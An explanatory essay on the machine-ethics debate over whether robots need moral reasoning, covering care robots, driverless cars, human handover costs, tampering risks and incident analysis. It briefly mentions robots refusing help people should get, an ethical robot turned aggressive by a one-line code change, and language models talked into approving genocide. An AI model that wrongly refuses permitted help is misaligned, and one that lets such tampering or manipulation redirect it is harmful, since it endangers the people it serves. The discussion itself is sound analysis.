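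Winfield pointed out in 2019 that only proper field trials could show whether moral robots would earn public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what the public is supposed to trust. People can trust an algorithm if they can inspect it, designers if they keep to a code of conduct, or a process if someone certifies it, as Fairtrade does for coffee. None of these requires a robot that reasons about ethics. The critics also see a contradiction in calling robots unpredictable and then asking people to trust them.

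The philosopher Erica Neely answers, in the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, that we trust other people because of how they usually act, even though they are neither transparent nor consistent. Winfield thinks it would help more if an elderly woman could ask her robot "what would you do if I fell down?" and then find that it behaved as she expected.

A robot with morals might refuse to help a burglar, but it might also refuse someone it should help. In an example from van Wynsberghe and Robbins, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, but her car's breathalyser stops the engine from starting. They also imagine an old man who asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine.

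Neely thinks whether the robot should fetch the wine depends on what the robot is for. A robot that only extends its owner's reach, like a grabbing stick for high shelves, should fetch it. A robot its owner has asked to look after his health probably shouldn't, unless he is dying and the wine is a comfort. The Andersons would have the robot follow his doctor's instructions. Both replies are sensible, and both leave most of the decision to people. Neely herself calls preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building moral machines.

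The boldest claim is that machines could reason about morality better than people do. James Gips, a computer scientist, suggested in 1994 that a robot could live as a moral saint, and the philosopher Eric Dietrich proposed leaving the planet to morally better machines. van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that nobody can call a machine morally better without a standard of comparison, and that consistency is good only if the machine's moral judgements are right. Rosas replies that we aren't so ignorant about morality, since few people would dismiss human rights as a fiction. He thinks people behave badly mainly out of selfishness and favouritism, which engineers needn't build into a machine.

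Winfield and colleagues report that the Andersons tested their program by asking five ethicists whether they agreed with its decisions in several areas. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100%, and was lowest on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. That question is central to the Andersons' work, but they also say that machines shouldn't act alone where there is no consensus, so a robot should perhaps often leave it to people.

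The critics also fear that people would lose their moral skills if they handed such decisions over. Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, compares this fear with Socrates' worry that writing would ruin people's memories, and says nobody has ever shown that it did. Formosa and Ryan take the critics' fear more seriously, but think the risk depends on how much people hand over.

The hope that building moral machines will teach us about morality has held up better. van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason, since emotion and irrelevant details affect our judgements. But a programmer who tries to write down a duty soon discovers what she left out. Winfield says he learned even from a very simple robot, which had to keep others from falling into a hole and couldn't always save them all. He learned, among other things, that robots don't resolve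 dilemmas better than people.

This is a good reason to do research, but not to sell robots, and the critics ask only for a halt to sales of robots that companies claim can reason ethically. In 2019, Winfield thought even this halt was premature, because commercial development hadn't started. A company could also avoid the halt by dropping the claim and selling the same robot.

The remaining argument, from complexity, is that a robot has to judge for itself because its designers can't foresee everything. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people can restrict where the robot operates. Nobody knows which move AlphaGo will make next, but this does no harm because all it can do is place stones on a board. Neely replies that restriction won't work for a machine that people want because it can do many things in many places. This disagreement is unresolved and depends on how much people can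 achieve without moral machines.

### Ways of managing without it

Ordinary safety engineering can handle many situations that designers didn't foresee. Suppose a hospital keeps a laundry robot to the service corridors, limits it to walking pace and has it stop whenever anything comes within a metre. The robot may meet a man on crutches, a lost child or a dropped doll. Its designers needn't have thought of any of these, because stopping is right each time. It is also much easier to test whether a robot stops than whether it judges well.

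Safety engineering has trouble when stopping a robot does harm. Suppose a robot is lifting a patient out of bed and she cries out in pain halfway. Holding her there, lowering her and carrying on might each hurt her, and the best choice depends on what is wrong. In Poulsen and colleagues, Fossa adds that a robot that stopped whenever a moral question came up would be less appealing.

Poulsen's own answer is to put safety limits around a small area of choice. His example is an autonomous wheelchair. It lets an impatient user take over the steering because her independence matters, but it takes back control if she is about to hit someone.

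People can also make the choices beforehand. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, argued in 2017 that there is little need to teach driverless cars ethics. The law already requires a car to stop at red lights and give way to pedestrians. They suggested that where the law leaves a choice open, a program could learn the owner's moral preferences and apply them. Like other critics of the crash dilemmas, they thought these cases were too extreme to build a theory on.

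People can decide what a car should do in an emergency months before it happens. This weakens one of Formosa and Ryan's main arguments, that the car has to make moral decisions by itself because nobody can bring a person in quickly enough. They describe a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if it can't avoid a crash, swerves towards the smaller group to maximise happiness. They consider this car a simple moral agent, but the Etzionis could say that a car running the same code is following a rule its programmers chose.

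An owner's preferences are a poor guide when somebody else bears the risk. A cyclist, for example, never agreed to the settings of the car behind her. Laws and designers' rules are fairer, but they cover only the situations their writers foresaw. This is why the care robot's formula for delivering medicine failed when the patient said she felt faint.

When there is time, the best alternative is probably to hand serious decisions to a person, who can deal with the unforeseen, ask questions and take responsibility. The robot can still help, as in Winfield and colleagues' description of one that monitors conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser. If the adviser suggests a medicine that the patient has reacted badly to before, the robot can warn the adviser, who then decides what to do.

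Handing decisions over to human operators is affordable if robots do it rarely. Suppose 100,000 home robots each call for help once a day, and each call takes three minutes. The calls would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 eight-hour shifts, so the company would need to staff one shift a day for every 160 robots. If each robot called 20 times a day, the company would need one shift for every 8 robots.

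Time is a bigger problem than cost. If an operator needs ten seconds to understand what is happening, a car moving at 14 metres per second will travel 140 metres in that time. Ben Byford, who presents a podcast on machine ethics, cites Goodall's view that it may be too optimistic to expect even the people inside a driverless car to stay alert. An operator who responds in time may still approve whatever the machine proposes, a danger also raised in the debate about meaningful human control of weapons.

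If none of this works, people can refuse to use a robot for the job. A common objection in the case of weapons is that a ban would come too late or that governments would ignore it. The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* answers that anti-personnel mines also existed before governments banned them, and that states have since destroyed 46 million. IEEE Spectrum's *Why we really should ban autonomous weapons* adds that the argument from futility would count against banning any weapon, yet the ban on biological weapons has been fairly successful. (The Soviet Union did run a secret biological weapons programme for years after signing it.)

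Refusing to build such robots also harms people. The Andersons point out that there aren't enough carers, so an old man who wants to stay in his own home may have either a robot to care for him or nobody. They think it is better to build robots for this work than not to, as long as the robots behave ethically. But they don't want machines to act alone where people disagree about what the machines should do. Both sides therefore accept that some jobs should be off limits to robots, but they disagree about how many.

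### What could go wrong if engineers succeed

In 2019 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave, Rune Nyrup, Karina Vold and Adrian Weller argued that there were good reasons to pursue machine ethics but also serious risks. One risk is that a machine that reasons about ethics may reason badly. Nurses also misjudge cases, but they often misjudge different kinds of case, so a colleague may notice the mistake. A fleet of 10,000 robots may share a single program, and if that program misjudges one kind of patient, every robot will make the same mistake and none will catch it in another.

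Someone may also tamper with the moral part of a robot's software. Winfield reports in Poulsen and colleagues that he and Dieter Vanderelst made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than a line of code. A robot that can work out which action is best for a person can usually work out which is worst, so changing a plus to a minus may be enough to make it choose the worst. An ordinary vacuum cleaner can't be altered this way because it doesn't make that calculation.

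Robots that run on language models may have a similar weakness, because people can sometimes change a model's behaviour with words, much as members of the public got Delphi to approve of genocide. Fleets of robots also share ordinary safety rules, which a hacker can change, so only part of this danger is specific to moral machines.

People may also credit a machine that talks about right and wrong with feelings and rights it doesn't have. A carer might, for example, risk her life by running back into a burning building to save a robot that is only an appliance. Formosa and Ryan think very simple moral machines, such as the car that counts pedestrians, have no important moral status. This is surely true of the car, but people are more likely to attribute feelings to a robot that chats to them every morning. If engineers ever build a machine that can suffer, people could wrongly assume that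 it can't and mistreat it.

Finally, people may stop taking responsibility. A nurse who has found the robot's judgement sound 99 times may not check it the hundredth time. The Andersons would blame a robot's designers and builders for its unethical behaviour. Formosa and Ryan compare a robot's owner to a dog's owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without controlling its every movement. Both approaches could work as legal rules, but they wouldn't keep the nurse in practice at judging for herself.

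### The cases that are left over

A robot needs moral judgement of its own only if it gets into serious situations that nobody foresaw, where no person can take over in time and no default, such as stopping, is good enough. The critics think people can keep robots out of such situations. Many machine ethicists think they will arise anyway in homes, streets and hospital wards. Neither side has measured how often they happen.

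The two sides disagreed less about the robots of 2019 than their argument suggests. Rosas wrote in Poulsen and colleagues that designers could use fixed rules to give a healthcare robot all the ethics it then needed, because the robot only had to establish the facts about a patient's needs. He expected this to change once machines could learn about any subject and move around freely.

Robots that take spoken instructions have since moved closer to that point. A robot with one job faces a fairly short list of situations, but nobody can write such a list for a home robot that accepts any request in plain English. Keeping the robot in the kitchen doesn't limit what people ask it to do there. A company can still limit the jobs, as Google DeepMind does by forbidding customers to use its robot reasoning model for healthcare.

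Incident records could help if investigators asked four questions about each case:

- Did the robot have the facts right?
- Had its designers foreseen this kind of situation?
- Could a person have stepped in before the robot had to act?
- Would stopping have been good enough?

The best-known failures of driverless cars give the machine ethicists little support. The test car that killed Elaine Herzberg had misidentified her, Waymo's designers had foreseen school buses, and a lower speed set in advance would probably have prevented the Santa Monica collision. The Cruise car's attempt to pull over comes closest to supporting them, but the car had already stopped and could have stayed where it was until a person had checked the scene.

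These records are probably biased against the machine ethicists, though. Companies report crashes and injuries, but a patient whose robot feeds her against her will may have no injury to report. If a robot has no rule about helping a man in need and so rolls past him, people are also unlikely to file a report. Roads have far more rules than living rooms, so evidence from cars may not apply to robots in homes.

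A small sample could also miss rare cases. If investigators reviewed 300 representative incidents and found none that called for moral judgement, they could be 95% confident that such cases made up less than about 1% of the total. With 10,000 serious incidents a year, that could still mean nearly 100 cases annually.

A better source would be the robots' own logs of when they called for help, how long a person took to answer and what happened in the meantime. A company could also run a moral component for a year without letting it control the robot, and record what it would have done. Independent judges who weren't told which choices were which could then compare its choices with those of the ordinary rules in cases where nobody answered in time. They would also need to review cases in which the ordinary rules worked well, because a moral component that helped in ten emergencies might have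 made foolish choices in a thousand routine situations.
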